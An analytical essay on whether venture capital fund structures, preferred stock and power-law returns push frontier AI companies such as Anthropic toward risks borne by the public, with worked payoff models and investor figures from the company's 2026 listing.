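# Venture capital incentives and catastrophic risk in frontier AI

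## How a venture fund works and the charge against it

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in exchange for shares. Most of the companies fail or do only modestly well, and a few grow large enough to pay for all the others. Intel, Apple and Genentech were among the early successes. Today much of the money goes to frontier AI, the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, received over 60% of the venture money committed to US start-ups in the first half of 2026.

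Critics argue that venture money pushes companies toward fast, risky plans, and that people with no part in the deal would suffer the worst results. Judging that argument requires knowing who in a venture fund gains when a company succeeds and who loses money when one fails.

### A dollar's way through a fund

Some of the money in venture funds comes from pension funds. Few American pension dollars went into venture funds before 1979, when the Department of Labor changed its reading of the "prudence" that the law demands of pension managers. *Adventure Capital* (Pollman, 2024) recounts that managers could then judge a risky holding as one part of a diversified whole, so a stake in start-ups that might fail was no longer imprudent in itself. New commitments to venture funds were $100 million to $200 million a year in the 1970s and passed $4 billion a year in the 1980s.

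A venture fund is a pool of such money with a planned life, usually ten years. The pension fund is a fund investor, or limited partner. It supplies money, takes no part in choosing companies, and can lose only what it commits. The fund manager, or general partner, is the venture firm that raises the pool, picks the start-ups and often sits on their boards. Managers typically charge a yearly fee of 2% of the committed money and keep 20% of the fund's profits, known as carried interest. These terms have barely changed in decades. Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* found that both figures were still the median for recent venture funds.

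If the manager charges the full 2% for ten years (many charge less in the later years), fees take 20 cents of the dollar and 80 cents reach start-ups. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, imagine a portfolio of twenty start-ups in which nineteen fail and one returns sixty times its cost. With 4 cents in each company, the winner brings back $2.40. The profit on the original dollar is $1.40, of which the manager keeps 28 cents, and the pension fund receives $2.12. If the winner returns only ten times its cost, the fund gets back 40 cents and the pension fund loses 60. The manager then earns no carried interest but bears none of the loss beyond what the firm's partners invested in the fund themselves.

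A start-up raises money in stages by selling new shares in a series of financing rounds, such as seed, Series A and Series B. Each round normally funds twelve to twenty-four months of operation. Existing investors usually have the right, but not the obligation, to invest more in the next round. Investors also get a say in how the company runs. The legal scholar Jennifer Fan, interviewed in Blanding's *Governing the Wild West of AI*, says the lead investor in every round used to ask for a board seat. Under that practice, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), founders tend to control the board at first, share control with investors after a few rounds, and may later find themselves in the minority. Investors also commonly negotiate vetoes over major decisions, such as a sale of the company.

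The fund buys preferred stock. When the company is sold, holders of preferred stock get their money back before founders and employees, who own common stock, receive anything. They can instead convert their shares into common stock and take a proportional part of the price. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a company with no other investors. Converting earns it more if the company sells for over $50 million, because 20% of the price is then more than $10 million. In a $20 million sale, the fund takes its $10 million back, since 20% would be only $4 million. In a $1 billion sale, it converts and takes $200 million.

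The sale of the software company Trados, which Broughman and Wansley describe, shows how much this priority can matter. The investors were entitled to the first $57.9 million of any price, and a buyer offered $60 million. The board had adopted a bonus plan that paid three executives $7.8 million out of the proceeds. The investors took the other $52.2 million, and the common shareholders got nothing. Trados had just reported a record quarterly profit, but its venture investors wanted to sell, partly because they preferred to spend their time on companies that might still become enormous. A former employee sued. In 2013 a Delaware judge found that the investors' directors had a conflict of interest but upheld the deal because the common stock had no realistic prospect of being worth anything.

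A sale like that is one kind of exit, in which a fund turns its shares back into cash. The alternatives are a stock market listing and a secondary sale, in which the fund sells its shares to another investor and the company receives no new money. Acquisitions are far more common than listings; Pollman cites an estimate of thirty to one. Because the fund has a planned end, its manager needs an exit within roughly ten to twelve years. A sound business that grows slowly and stays private for forty years may suit a family, but it is close to useless to a venture fund because it provides no exit in that time.

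### Why a gamble can be worth more than a sure thing

Limited liability also protects shareholders in every ordinary company, venture-backed or not. They can lose their investment, but they do not owe the company's remaining debts or damages. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets causes $5 billion of harm, and a court orders it to pay in full. An investor who paid $10 million for shares loses $10 million, while the people the company injured are left $4 billion short. Nothing limits the investor's possible gain. Pollman contrasts a possible loss of one times the investment with a possible gain of a hundred times or more.

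Payoffs that stop falling at some point but go on rising are convex. A convex payoff gains more from a good outcome than it loses from an equally bad one, so its expected value goes up with variance, the spread of possible results. A very small example is enough to show it. Take a company that will certainly be worth 1, and a claim that pays whatever the company is worth above 1. The claim is worth nothing. Now the company's managers exchange the sure thing for an even chance of 0 or 2. On average the company is still worth 1, but the claim now pays 0 half the time and 1 half the time:

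½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The gamble creates no value. The first 1 of the company's worth belongs to someone else, who had a certain 1 before the exchange and has an expected 0.5 after it, so the holder of the convex claim gains exactly what that person loses.

Common stock that ranks behind preferred stock is a claim of this kind, and so is the manager's carried interest, which pays only on profits. Shares in a company that might owe more in damages than its assets are worth are another example, and in that case whoever the company injures bears the loss.

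The fund's own preferred stock rewards risk less consistently than critics sometimes suggest. With the 20% stake from the earlier example, a certain sale at $10 million pays the fund $10 million, while an even chance of nothing or $20 million pays it $5 million on average. The fund should take the certain sale, much as the Trados investors did. At higher values, the gamble can pay more. A certain sale at $50 million still pays $10 million, but an even chance of $20 million or $80 million pays $13 million on average. The fund should therefore favor risk mainly when a very large success is within reach, as it is for a leading AI company.

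Diversification also makes investors tolerant of risk, though in a different way. A pension fund with stakes in hundreds of companies loses little when one fails, so it is indifferent to the spread of results at any single company, though it has no preference for a wider spread. A fully diversified investor with an ordinary share of gains and losses would back the plan with the higher average result, regardless of its risk. Most of a founder's wealth, by contrast, sits in one company, so a founder may refuse a risky plan that would be better on average. Broughman and Wansley's argument relies heavily on this difference between investors and founders.

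### The charge in three links

Broughman and Wansley conclude that investors and founders strike a bargain over risk that leaves "society at large" carrying some of it without compensation. Their examples come from start-ups in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant made a similar complaint about AI developers, writing of "privatized profits but socialized harms". The expert reasoned that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from an AI that could automate the economy, while nobody would be left to hold them liable if the same AI led to human extinction. The expert thought both facts push developers to rush and to spend too little on safety.

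In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, West (2026) similarly accused AI firms of courting risks that "the wider economy and the public" bear along with the firms. But the testimony concerns debt, data centres and the danger of a financial crash, and much of the spending in question comes from large technology companies, so it supports the general complaint about AI firms better than one about venture funds.

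Applied to venture capital and catastrophic risk, the charge is a chain of three claims:

1. A venture fund's payoff rewards variance and speed.
2. Investors can pass that preference on to the companies they finance.
3. The worst losses fall on outsiders, meaning people whom a company may harm but who have no contract with it and no share in its gains.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

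Much of the money in AI start-ups comes from investors that are not venture funds and want different things from their investment. Weiss reports that deals with corporate investors, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, accounted for 89.7% of the capital that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% ranked financial return above strategic aims such as early access to a technology. Such an investor might still press for speed, as Weiss points out, but the ten-year fund and the carried interest would not be the cause.

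Investors may also want a company to gamble but lack the power to make it do so. According to figures cited by Broughman and Wansley, venture investors controlled 37.3% of start-up boards after the Series A round in 2002, but only 10.1% in 2017. Competition for the best companies weakens investors further. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) describes them as competing for stakes in a few AI companies, with much of their uninvested money in funds that have little time left to invest it. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than most start-ups by giving formal powers to bodies that are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

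Board seats are a poor measure of influence, though. Weiss argues that cash and computing power can matter as much as votes. Broughman and Wansley similarly argue that an investor who can refuse to fund the next financing round has influence over the company even without a seat. That influence is weaker if others would readily fund the round instead, so a single fund's threat to stay out probably matters little to a company that many investors want to back.

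Competition between AI developers could produce the same behaviour without pressure from investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful rivals. That would be true even if every developer were funded by bank loans or its own revenue, so a venture-backed company's speed is weak evidence for the charge. Stronger evidence would be a case where its managers took a risk that they would have declined under different owners.

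Many of the losses stay with the company. It can pay for an ordinary accident out of its own funds, and the prospect of paying gives its managers a reason to take care. But according to an essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, a firm's liability is limited in practice to what it can pay, and victims bear the rest. The claim that outsiders bear the losses is therefore most plausible for catastrophes and for harms too diffuse or delayed to trace to their source. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls such risks a negative externality, economists' term for a cost that an activity imposes on people who take no part in it.

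People outside the deal can also benefit. Pollman quotes a researcher who says the social value of venture capital surely exceeds the returns to its investors, citing memory chips and recombinant insulin. This is a serious defence of the industry as a whole, but a much weaker defence of a single company whose failure could do damage on a scale that no earlier start-up could, because the gains from insulin do not reduce that risk.

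### Two kinds of risk

So far "risk" has covered two things that must be kept separate in the charge. Commercial variance is the spread in what a company may be worth to its owners, depending on whether its product fails, dominates its market, or lands somewhere in between. The risk of harming outsiders is the chance and size of damage to everyone else. Under the conditions above, venture investors have reason to like commercial variance, but nothing in a fund's structure gives them a direct interest in putting outsiders at risk.

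The financial risk to a company's investors can be high while the danger to the public is low, or the reverse. Juicero, a start-up that sold a juicing machine and shut down in 2017, was a risky investment but endangered hardly anyone. Conversely, a company could earn steady income from an AI model that carries a small chance of helping somebody build a biological weapon.

Weiss gives an example in which the safer course for the public is the more variable one for the owners. A hypothetical start-up called Alpha has an expected sale value of $100 million, and its managers are considering a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature has a 50% chance of raising Alpha's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million, because of its cost, for an average of $105 million. A shareholder who owns half of Alpha gains $2.5 million on average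 and votes in favour. Another shareholder also owns half, but under terms that cap the payout at $50 million. This shareholder would receive $45 million in the bad case and $50 million in the good one, which is $2.5 million less on average than without the feature, and so has a financial reason to vote against it. In this case, a rule that makes owners less willing to accept variance also makes the safety feature less likely.

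The charge requires the opposite pattern, in which a plan that widens the range of results for owners also raises the danger to outsiders. One way this can happen is through "blitzscaling", which Broughman and Wansley describe as a strategy of growing at top speed by hiring people without vetting them, releasing unfinished products and neglecting compliance with the law. Those shortcuts raise the odds of both dominating a market and collapsing, and they also remove checks that protect other people. How much danger they add depends on the product. A half-finished juicer and a half-tested AI model may be equally risky investments for a fund without being equally dangerous to outsiders, so anyone making the charge has to establish the link between the two risks for each company, and often for each decision.

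## Anthropic's venture backers and the power law of returns

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes shares that employees have a right to but do not yet own (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). More than 400 venture investors had bought shares by then (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). Their gains are a test of the charge's first claim, that a venture fund's payoff rewards variance.

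### What the backers paid and what they held

Menlo Ventures, a fifty-year-old Silicon Valley firm, first invested in 2023, when Anthropic had no revenue and no product on sale but was already valued at over $4 billion. In 虎嗅网's *Anthropic 早期投资人深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview, Menlo partner Matt Murphy says that under the usual venture rules the investment did not belong in any fund. Menlo later wanted to lead a financing round at an $18 billion valuation, so it raised a special fund to hold only Anthropic. Murphy had to ask institutions such as state pension funds for money without showing them Anthropic's financial forecasts, and he worried for 30 to 45 days that he would fail to raise it. He puts the special fund at over $500 million, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026) gives $750 million. Another Menlo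 partner, Shawn Carolan, called the investment a "bet-the-firm moment", according to 楊's *押寶AI巨頭Anthropic奏效！Menlo Ventures成功募資30億美元新基金* (2026).

Sound Ventures, co-founded by the talent manager Guy Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher, also first invested in Anthropic in 2023. It put in $35 million at a valuation of roughly $5 billion (Giella, *Ashton Kutcher's Anthropic Investment Pushes Him Toward Billionaire Status*). It kept investing in later rounds, for a total of about $435 million. Its dedicated AI fund, launched the same spring, held only $240 million and also had a stake in OpenAI, so much of the Anthropic money must have come from elsewhere.

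Lightspeed Venture Partners invested later, at much higher valuations. It led the March 2025 round at $61.5 billion and co-led another that September at $183 billion (Anthropic, 2025). GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists Lightspeed among the investors in the May 2026 round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

Notable Capital invested in the same March 2025 round as Lightspeed. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, reports that the firm invested roughly 10% of the US portion of a fund of over $1 billion. Notable mostly backs very young companies and had never invested at so high a valuation in 25 years, and the decision perplexed many of its fund investors.

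The last column below gives the multiple, meaning the value of the holding divided by the money put in.

| Firm | Entry | Anthropic's value at entry | Total put in | Worth at listing | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo | 2023 | over $4 billion | about $1 billion | $20–25 billion | 20x to 25x |
| Sound | 2023 | about $5 billion | $435 million | about $7 billion | about 16x |
| Notable | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about 10% of the US part of a fund | not reported | about 15x |
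| Lightspeed | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | over $3.5 billion | about $25 billion | about 7x |

*Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives the $25 billion figures, which are based on the offering price. *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026) cites a lower Reuters estimate for Menlo's stake, at more than $20 billion. The amounts invested come from *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund* (Dina, 2026) for Menlo and *Anthropic IPO prices today as early VCs line up 10x returns* (Dina, 2026) for Lightspeed.

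Anthropic's value rose about 24-fold between Notable's purchase and the listing, but Notable made only 15 times its money. Such a gap usually comes from dilution, because each later round creates new shares and so reduces the fraction of the company that each old share represents. A 15-fold return on a tenth of the fund's US money is still one and a half times all of that money, so the Anthropic stake alone would produce a profit before fees even if every other US company in the fund failed.

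These gains are valuations, and Faisal notes that none of the figures show how much cash any investor has made by selling shares. Several firms, including Lightspeed, planned to buy more shares in the offering. Murphy said that Menlo had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five of its investors, but that may include unsold shares. Early holders often cannot sell for months after a listing, and the price changes in the meantime. On the second day of trading, the shares fell 8.5% to $88.91, which cut about $2.5 billion from the value of a holding that had been worth $25 billion at the offering price.

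The returns in the table are not the normal reward for backing a frontier AI company. More than 20 firms turned Anthropic down, according to another of its investors, Anjney Midha. Bessemer Venture Partners, whose stake was worth about $10 billion at the listing, warned in an April 2024 memo that it could lose some or all of its money. The press tends to cover the winners rather than funds that put the same sum into a failed rival, but judging what venture funds earn from variance requires counting both.

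### A few investments produce most of the money

*Performance Data and the "Babe Ruth" Effect in Venture Capital*, published in 2015 by Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers about 7,000 investments made between 1975 and 2014, using data from Horsley Bridge, an investor in many venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the total returns. The best funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than merely good funds did. Dixon compared them to Babe Ruth, the baseball player famous for both home runs and strikeouts.

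The venture firm Correlation Ventures analyzed over 21,000 American financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than they cost. About 4% returned at least ten times the money invested, and about 0.4% at least fifty times. Large wins were more common in Horsley Bridge's data, perhaps because it picked the funds it invested in, presumably with some success.

Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, describe this pattern with a Pareto distribution, the standard mathematical form of a power law. They work at Moonfire, another venture firm. Let X be the multiple on a single investment. Its density, which gives the relative likelihood of each outcome, is

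f(x) = (1.05 / 0.35) × (x / 0.35)^(−2.05), for x ≥ 0.35

The exponent, 2.05, controls how quickly large returns become rare, and 0.35 is the smallest return the formula allows. Adding up the density above a given level gives the chance of beating that level:

P(X > x) = (0.35 / x)^1.05

Setting x to 1 gives 33%, so the other 67% of investments lose money. Setting it to 10 gives 3%, and setting it to 100 gives 0.26%, or about one investment in 380. A multiple ten times as large is about eleven times rarer. The median investment returns 68 cents on the dollar. These figures are close to what Correlation counted.

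### How much the largest wins matter

The formula also shows how much a fund would lose if its winners could not grow so large. Suppose that any return above some cap M counts as M. The average is then 0.35 plus the area under the curve P(X > x) between 0.35 and M, which works out as

average = 0.35 × [21 − 20 × (0.35 / M)^0.05]

The table applies this to several caps. The last column shows what fund investors would receive under the fee terms of the earlier example, in which 80 cents of each dollar reach start-ups and the manager keeps 20% of any profit.

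| Cap on each return | Average multiple | Left for fund investors, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.43x | $1.12 |
| 100x | 2.07x | $1.53 |
| 1,000x | 2.65x | $1.89 |
| 20,000x | 3.30x | $2.31 |
| None | 7.35x | $4.90 |

With the cap at 10x, fund investors get back $1.12 for each dollar, perhaps after ten years, which is a poor return on money they could have put in government bonds. Raising the cap to 100x changes the outcome of only 3% of investments but more than quadruples the profit. With a cap of 1,000x, the 3% of investments that return more than 10x produce 57% of all the money returned, very close to the share in Dixon's data. This is the strongest evidence for the first claim in the charge. A fund that avoided every company with a small chance of becoming enormous would struggle to justify its fees.

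OpenAI once capped returns for its first outside investors at 100x. If every start-up did the same, the average return in this model would be only about a fifth lower than with a cap of 1,000x.

The uncapped average of 7.35x is a mathematical result rather than a forecast. Farina and colleagues point out that real returns have limits. The best recent ones ranged from about 50x to more than 1,000x, and one of the largest known, the first individual investment in Google, returned an estimated 20,000x. More than half of the uncapped average comes from returns above 20,000x. The cap would have to be about 10^19 to bring the average within 10% of 7.35x, and at that multiple a single dollar could become more money than exists in the world. The uncapped average is also very sensitive to the exponent. Raising the exponent from 2.05 to 2.10 lowers the uncapped average to 3.85x, while the average capped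 at 100x falls only from 2.07x to 1.86x. At an exponent of 2 or less, the uncapped average is infinite.

The formula also understates losses. It caps them at 65%, although many start-ups return nothing. Farina and colleagues correct this by rescaling the losing returns to run from zero to 1x. The correction lowers every average in the table by about 0.16, so a fund with no returns above 10x would do little more than return its investors' money.

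Investors can want high variance in each company and still want a fairly safe fund. Farina and colleagues simulated 100,000 funds for each of many portfolio sizes, choosing the investments at random. The chance of losing money was close to zero for funds with more than 200 companies, because a single large win paid for many failures. None of the simulated funds with 100 companies returned less than 0.55x. A fund this diversified can therefore tolerate very risky plans at every company it backs, as long as the companies do not all fail together. Menlo's special fund, by contrast, put all its money in one company, so it had no other investments to offset a failure.

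### Is the reward for risk or for skill?

Under the power law, funds need large wins, but it is harder to establish whether a fund earns more by deliberately taking more risk. In *The Price of Diversifiable Risk in Venture Capital and Private Equity* (2013), Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf found that funds with more idiosyncratic risk earned their investors higher returns after fees. Idiosyncratic risk means the swings in a fund's returns that movements in the wider market do not explain.

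In standard finance theory, this kind of risk should earn no extra return, because a pension fund can remove it by holding many different funds. Ewens, Jones and Rhodes-Kropf attribute the extra return to how fund managers are paid. A manager's pay is tied to one fund to give the manager a reason to work hard, so the manager cannot diversify as the pension fund can. Managers therefore insist on paying less for riskier start-ups. The pension fund buys at the same low price and shares the benefit, although the risk hardly affects it.

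If that explanation is right, it weakens the charge, because it implies that managers dislike risk and want compensation for bearing it. Managers who wanted risk would compete for the riskiest start-ups and push up their prices until the extra return disappeared. Managers have a reason to like risk because carried interest is convex, but they also have a reason to fear it because so much of their pay depends on one fund. The premium suggests that, at least when they negotiate a price, they are often more averse to risk than attracted to it.

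Luck could produce the same pattern, though. Suppose two funds each choose twenty start-ups in exactly the same way. In both funds, nineteen start-ups return half their cost, but the twentieth returns 60x in the first fund and only 2x in the second. The first fund averages almost 3.5x and the second less than 0.6x. The first fund's returns are also far more spread out, so anyone who measures risk by that spread will call it the riskier fund. Whenever returns have a long upper tail, a lucky draw raises both the measured average and the measured risk. A study that sorts funds by the risk in their past returns has to rule this out before it can conclude that taking risk pays.

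Skill is a third possibility. A manager who can recognise an exceptional company may sensibly put a lot of money into it, which makes the fund both concentrated and successful. Farina and colleagues represent a skilled manager by lowering the exponent to 1.85, which raises the share of investments beating 10x from 3% to nearly 6% and lowers the share that lose money from 67% to 59%. Unlike the skilled manager in this model, Dixon's best funds had more losses as well as more wins than the good ones, which suggests a willingness to back companies that usually fail, not just better judgment.

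The Anthropic investments don't settle whether venture returns come from judgment or from appetite for risk. Notable invested after seeing software developers increasingly choose Claude over ChatGPT, which is evidence of judgment, while Menlo ignored its funds' ordinary limits, which is evidence of appetite for risk. Both firms were right, but one success doesn't show how often they would be. The data support the claim that the best returns come from rare, very large wins more strongly than the claim that taking more risk of any kind makes a fund more money.

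### Money and exits in 2026

Start-up funding has become almost as concentrated as start-up returns, with most of the US total now going to OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion in total and OpenAI more than $180 billion, according to a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. These figures include money from large technology companies and sovereign funds as well as venture firms. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before listing in 2012, and Uber raised roughly $20 billion before listing in 2019.

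Exits were just as lopsided. SpaceX listed in June at $1.77 trillion and Anthropic in November at about $1.5 trillion. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, said both valuations were about ten times that of any earlier American company going public. Somesh Dash, a partner at the venture firm IVP, hopes that at least six AI companies will list in late 2027 at more than $10 billion each. Any one of those would be a major success by older standards, but six listings at $10 billion would together be worth about 4% of Anthropic's valuation at listing.

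Concentration on this scale makes missing a winner very costly, so venture firms have become more willing to own direct competitors. They used to avoid this because of the conflict of interest, but at least 95 investors now own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona said that few large funds want to admit they missed both.

Venture firms' ownership stakes have also shrunk. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it listed, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. No venture firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic, and Menlo and Lightspeed each own around 2% or less. A fund can now make tens of billions of dollars from a company in which it is a minor shareholder. Its financial incentive is therefore larger than ever, but its small stake makes it harder to assume that this incentive determines what the company does.

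### From outliers to danger

Venture funds need rare, enormous successes, so they favour companies whose commercial outcomes vary widely. This does not by itself lead them to favour companies that endanger the public. If two companies have the same chance of returning 100x, a fund has no financial reason to choose the one that is more dangerous to the public.

Safety starts to conflict with investors' financial interests when it reduces the chance of a large win. For example, a start-up might have a 3% chance of returning 100x and a 97% chance of returning nothing, so that each dollar invested is worth $3 on average. Delaying a product for more testing might let rivals get ahead and cut the chance of success to 2.7%, but also remove a 1% risk that an accident ruins the company just as it succeeds. The delay would then cost the investor 30 cents per dollar invested and save about 3 cents.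 An investor who cares only about money would oppose it, whether the accident would cost the public $10 million or $10 trillion.

That result depends heavily on how much delay is assumed to hurt the company's prospects. If testing took a week and left those prospects unchanged, the same investor would welcome it, since 3 cents is better than nothing. The power law makes delay expensive only in markets where a short lead decides who becomes the outlier. It is debatable whether frontier AI is such a market, since Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when Menlo and Notable bought their shares and still became the larger success for its investors.

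An investor with a large gain also has much less reason to favor variance than one who has just invested, whose possible loss is small beside the possible gain. Menlo risked about $1 billion and now has over $20 billion to lose. If it were offered an even chance of doubling a $25 billion stake or losing all of it, it would gain nothing on average by accepting, and its partners would probably refuse. At the usual 20%, their carried interest on a $24 billion profit would be $4.8 billion, and they would lose 20 cents of it for every dollar the stake declined.

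Anthropic's shareholders can still lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a plan had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would make the company worthless. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, shareholders would break even if the plan added slightly more than $15 billion to its value in the other 99% of cases. The potential loss is a substantial deterrent, far greater than any a young start-up faces. But if the catastrophe would cost everyone else $20 trillion, a 1% chance of it costs them $200 billion on average, about thirteen times the gain that would satisfy the shareholders. A large gain on their investment therefore gives owners a good reason to prevent disasters that cost up to roughly the value of their company, but no additional reason to prevent larger ones.

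The pension funds and endowments that invest in venture funds also hold shares and bonds across the whole economy, so a catastrophe costing trillions would hurt them beyond the loss of their venture investments. This gives them a financial reason for caution that venture managers lack, but they do not choose the companies or sit on the boards. An investor with shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it has less reason to want a race between them. It would still profit, however, if racing made the whole market grow faster.

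By this reasoning, investors in companies that are behind should favor high-variance strategies most. Murphy counts more than 70 newer developers of large AI models, many raising around $1 billion in their first major round, and expects most to end badly. Their investors are in roughly the same position as Menlo in 2023, with little to lose beyond the money they put in. A reckless plan with a small chance of catching up could be worth the risk to them, even if it would be foolish for Anthropic's shareholders.

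## A founder's choice between a safe plan and a risky one

A venture fund may want a company to gamble, but the founders usually choose the plan, and most of their wealth is in that one company. *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle* (2025) points out that the same board decision can therefore pay founders and investors very differently. Broughman and Wansley built a small model of how an investor could lead a cautious founder to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. The model bears on the charge's second claim, that investors can pass their preference for risk on to the companies they finance.

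The start-up in the model needs $20 million. An early investor supplies $10 million, and the founder then commits the company to a safe plan or a risky one. Good or bad news then arrives with equal probability, and a later investor (possibly the same firm) supplies the other $10 million at a price that reflects the news. A second piece of news, also equally likely to be good or bad, determines what a buyer pays for the company. Each plan therefore has four equally likely outcomes, shown here in millions of dollars.

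| Early news | Later news | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 12 | 0 |
| Bad | Good | 25 | 50 |
| Good | Bad | 20 | 0 |
| Good | Good | 75 | 150 |
| Average | | 33 | 50 |

The risky plan is worth $17 million more on average but leaves nothing half the time. The investors cannot write the choice into a contract, because business plans in the model are too complicated to describe in advance.

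The founder has no other wealth, and their utility is the square root of their payout in millions of dollars. A sure $4 million has a utility of 2, and $16 million has a utility of 4. An even chance of nothing or $16 million pays $8 million on average, but its expected utility is only 2, so the founder values it the same as a sure $4 million. The investors are diversified and care only about the average payout.

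### When everyone holds common stock

Suppose first that the investors buy common stock, the same kind the founder holds. The later investor wants a stake worth $10 million on average. If the founder chose the safe plan and the early news was bad, the company will sell for $12 million or $25 million, an average of $18.5 million, so the investor asks for 10/18.5, or 54.1%. After good news the average is $47.5 million and the investor asks for 21.1%. Under the risky plan, the investor asks for 40% after bad news and 13.3% after good news.

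The founder and the early investor divide what remains. The early investor's stake shrinks all the founder's payouts in the same proportion, so it cannot change which plan the founder prefers, and the sums below leave it out. The founder's average utility is

safe plan: ¼ × (√5.5 + √11.5 + √15.8 + √59.2) = 4.35

risky plan: ¼ × (√0 + √30 + √0 + √130) = 4.22

The founder picks the safe plan, although the risky one pays $40 million on average and the safe one only $23 million. Squaring each plan's expected utility gives the guaranteed amount the founder would value equally, which is $18.9 million for the safe plan and $17.8 million for the risky one.

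### What preferred stock changes

If the investors instead buy participating preferred stock, they get their money back first and then also take a share of whatever is left. Holders of the convertible kind described earlier have to choose between the two. The founder receives nothing until the investors have recovered their $20 million.

That wipes out the founder's payout in the two weaker endings of the safe plan, at $12 million and $20 million. The other two leave $5 million and $55 million. Under the risky plan, $30 million or $130 million remains after a good ending, and the later investor takes $10 million of it on average terms that make up for the chance of losing everything. The founder's side keeps $20 million or $120 million:

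safe plan: ¼ × (√0 + √5 + √0 + √55) = 2.41

risky plan: ¼ × (√0 + √20 + √0 + √120) = 3.86

The table puts the two cases side by side, in millions of dollars and again before the early investor's share.

| Founder's payout | Common, safe | Common, risky | Preferred, safe | Preferred, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, then bad news | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, then good news | 11.5 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
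| Good, then bad news | 15.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, then good news | 59.2 | 130 | 55 | 120 |
| Average | 23 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| Equivalent certain sum | 18.9 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 |

At a given ownership share, preferred stock makes both plans worse for the founder. It shifts the founder's choice to the risky plan because it hurts the safe plan far more, removing the decent payout in bad endings that was the safe plan's main attraction. Without that payout, the risky plan pays the founder at least as much as the safe one in all four endings, so even a founder far more risk-averse than the one in the model would choose it.

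Participating stock has become less common since 2008, and Broughman and Wansley concede that convertible stock affects founders' risk-taking less consistently. Near the price at which investors convert, it can even discourage a founder from taking risks. But like participating stock, it leaves founders with nothing in a poor sale. Broughman and Wansley think this matters more in practice, since roughly three-quarters of founders receive nothing at exit.

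### Where the investor's appetite comes from

In the earlier example of a 20% stake, investors with convertible preferred stock gained from some gambles. With participating preferred stock, they never gain from added risk alone. Their payout is concave because they collect every dollar up to $20 million and only a fraction of each dollar beyond it. The founder's payout is convex because it stays at zero up to $20 million and rises after that.

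At the model's own prices, the early investor gains nothing directly from the risky plan. This investor pays $10 million for the right to repayment plus 14.3% of what remains, a share that the later round then dilutes. The investor receives $10 million on average if the founder takes the risky plan. Under the safe plan on the same terms, the investor receives $2 million, $10.7 million, $10 million or $17.9 million, for a slightly higher average of $10.1 million. (The safe-plan figures follow the paper's formula, which repays the later investor first.) The founder collects the whole $17 million increase in the company's average value.

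The investor benefits less directly. Competition forces each fund to offer the best terms it can afford, and a fund that can count on the founder to choose the risky plan can afford better terms. In the model, its offer is worth $30 million to the founder on average, compared with $13 million from a founder-friendly investor who buys common stock and expects the safe plan. Because the fund is diversified, it can make that offer despite the 50% chance that the company fails.

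A larger possible win also gives the investor a direct reason to prefer the risky plan. If the best outcome were $300 million instead of $150 million, the same early stake would return an average of $15.4 million under the risky plan and still $10.1 million under the safe one. Funds that depend on a few enormous wins look for such companies. The investor's appetite for risk therefore comes from the size of the possible win, the rest of the portfolio and, to a lesser extent, the manager's carried interest. The right to be repaid first reduces that appetite.

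### Risk in exchange for protection

Preferred stock gets the founder to choose the risky plan after signing, but it also makes signing less attractive. After the early investor takes a share, the founder receives nothing in two outcomes, $17.1 million in a third and $102.9 million in the best. The average is $30 million, but this founder values the gamble the same as a guaranteed $12.7 million. Offering a higher price for the shares is an inefficient remedy, because most of the extra money comes in outcomes where the founder is already rich.

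Broughman and Wansley argue that investors compete by offering founders protection. In their model, a monitoring investor replaces the founder after bad early news, while a founder-friendly investor leaves the founder in charge. Replacing the founder raises the company's value by 10%, but the founder loses the enjoyment of running it, which they value at $2 million. In their deliberately close example, both offers are worth about $14.7 million to the founder after accounting for money, risk and enjoyment of the job, with the friendly one ahead by a few tens of thousands of dollars.

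Suppose the friendly investor also promises to buy $2 million of the founder's shares, at a fair price, if the early news is good. The founder's average payout stays at $30 million, but the deal is now worth $17.2 million to the founder, about $2.5 million more than before. The $2 million adds this much value because it is all the founder gets in one of the four endings.

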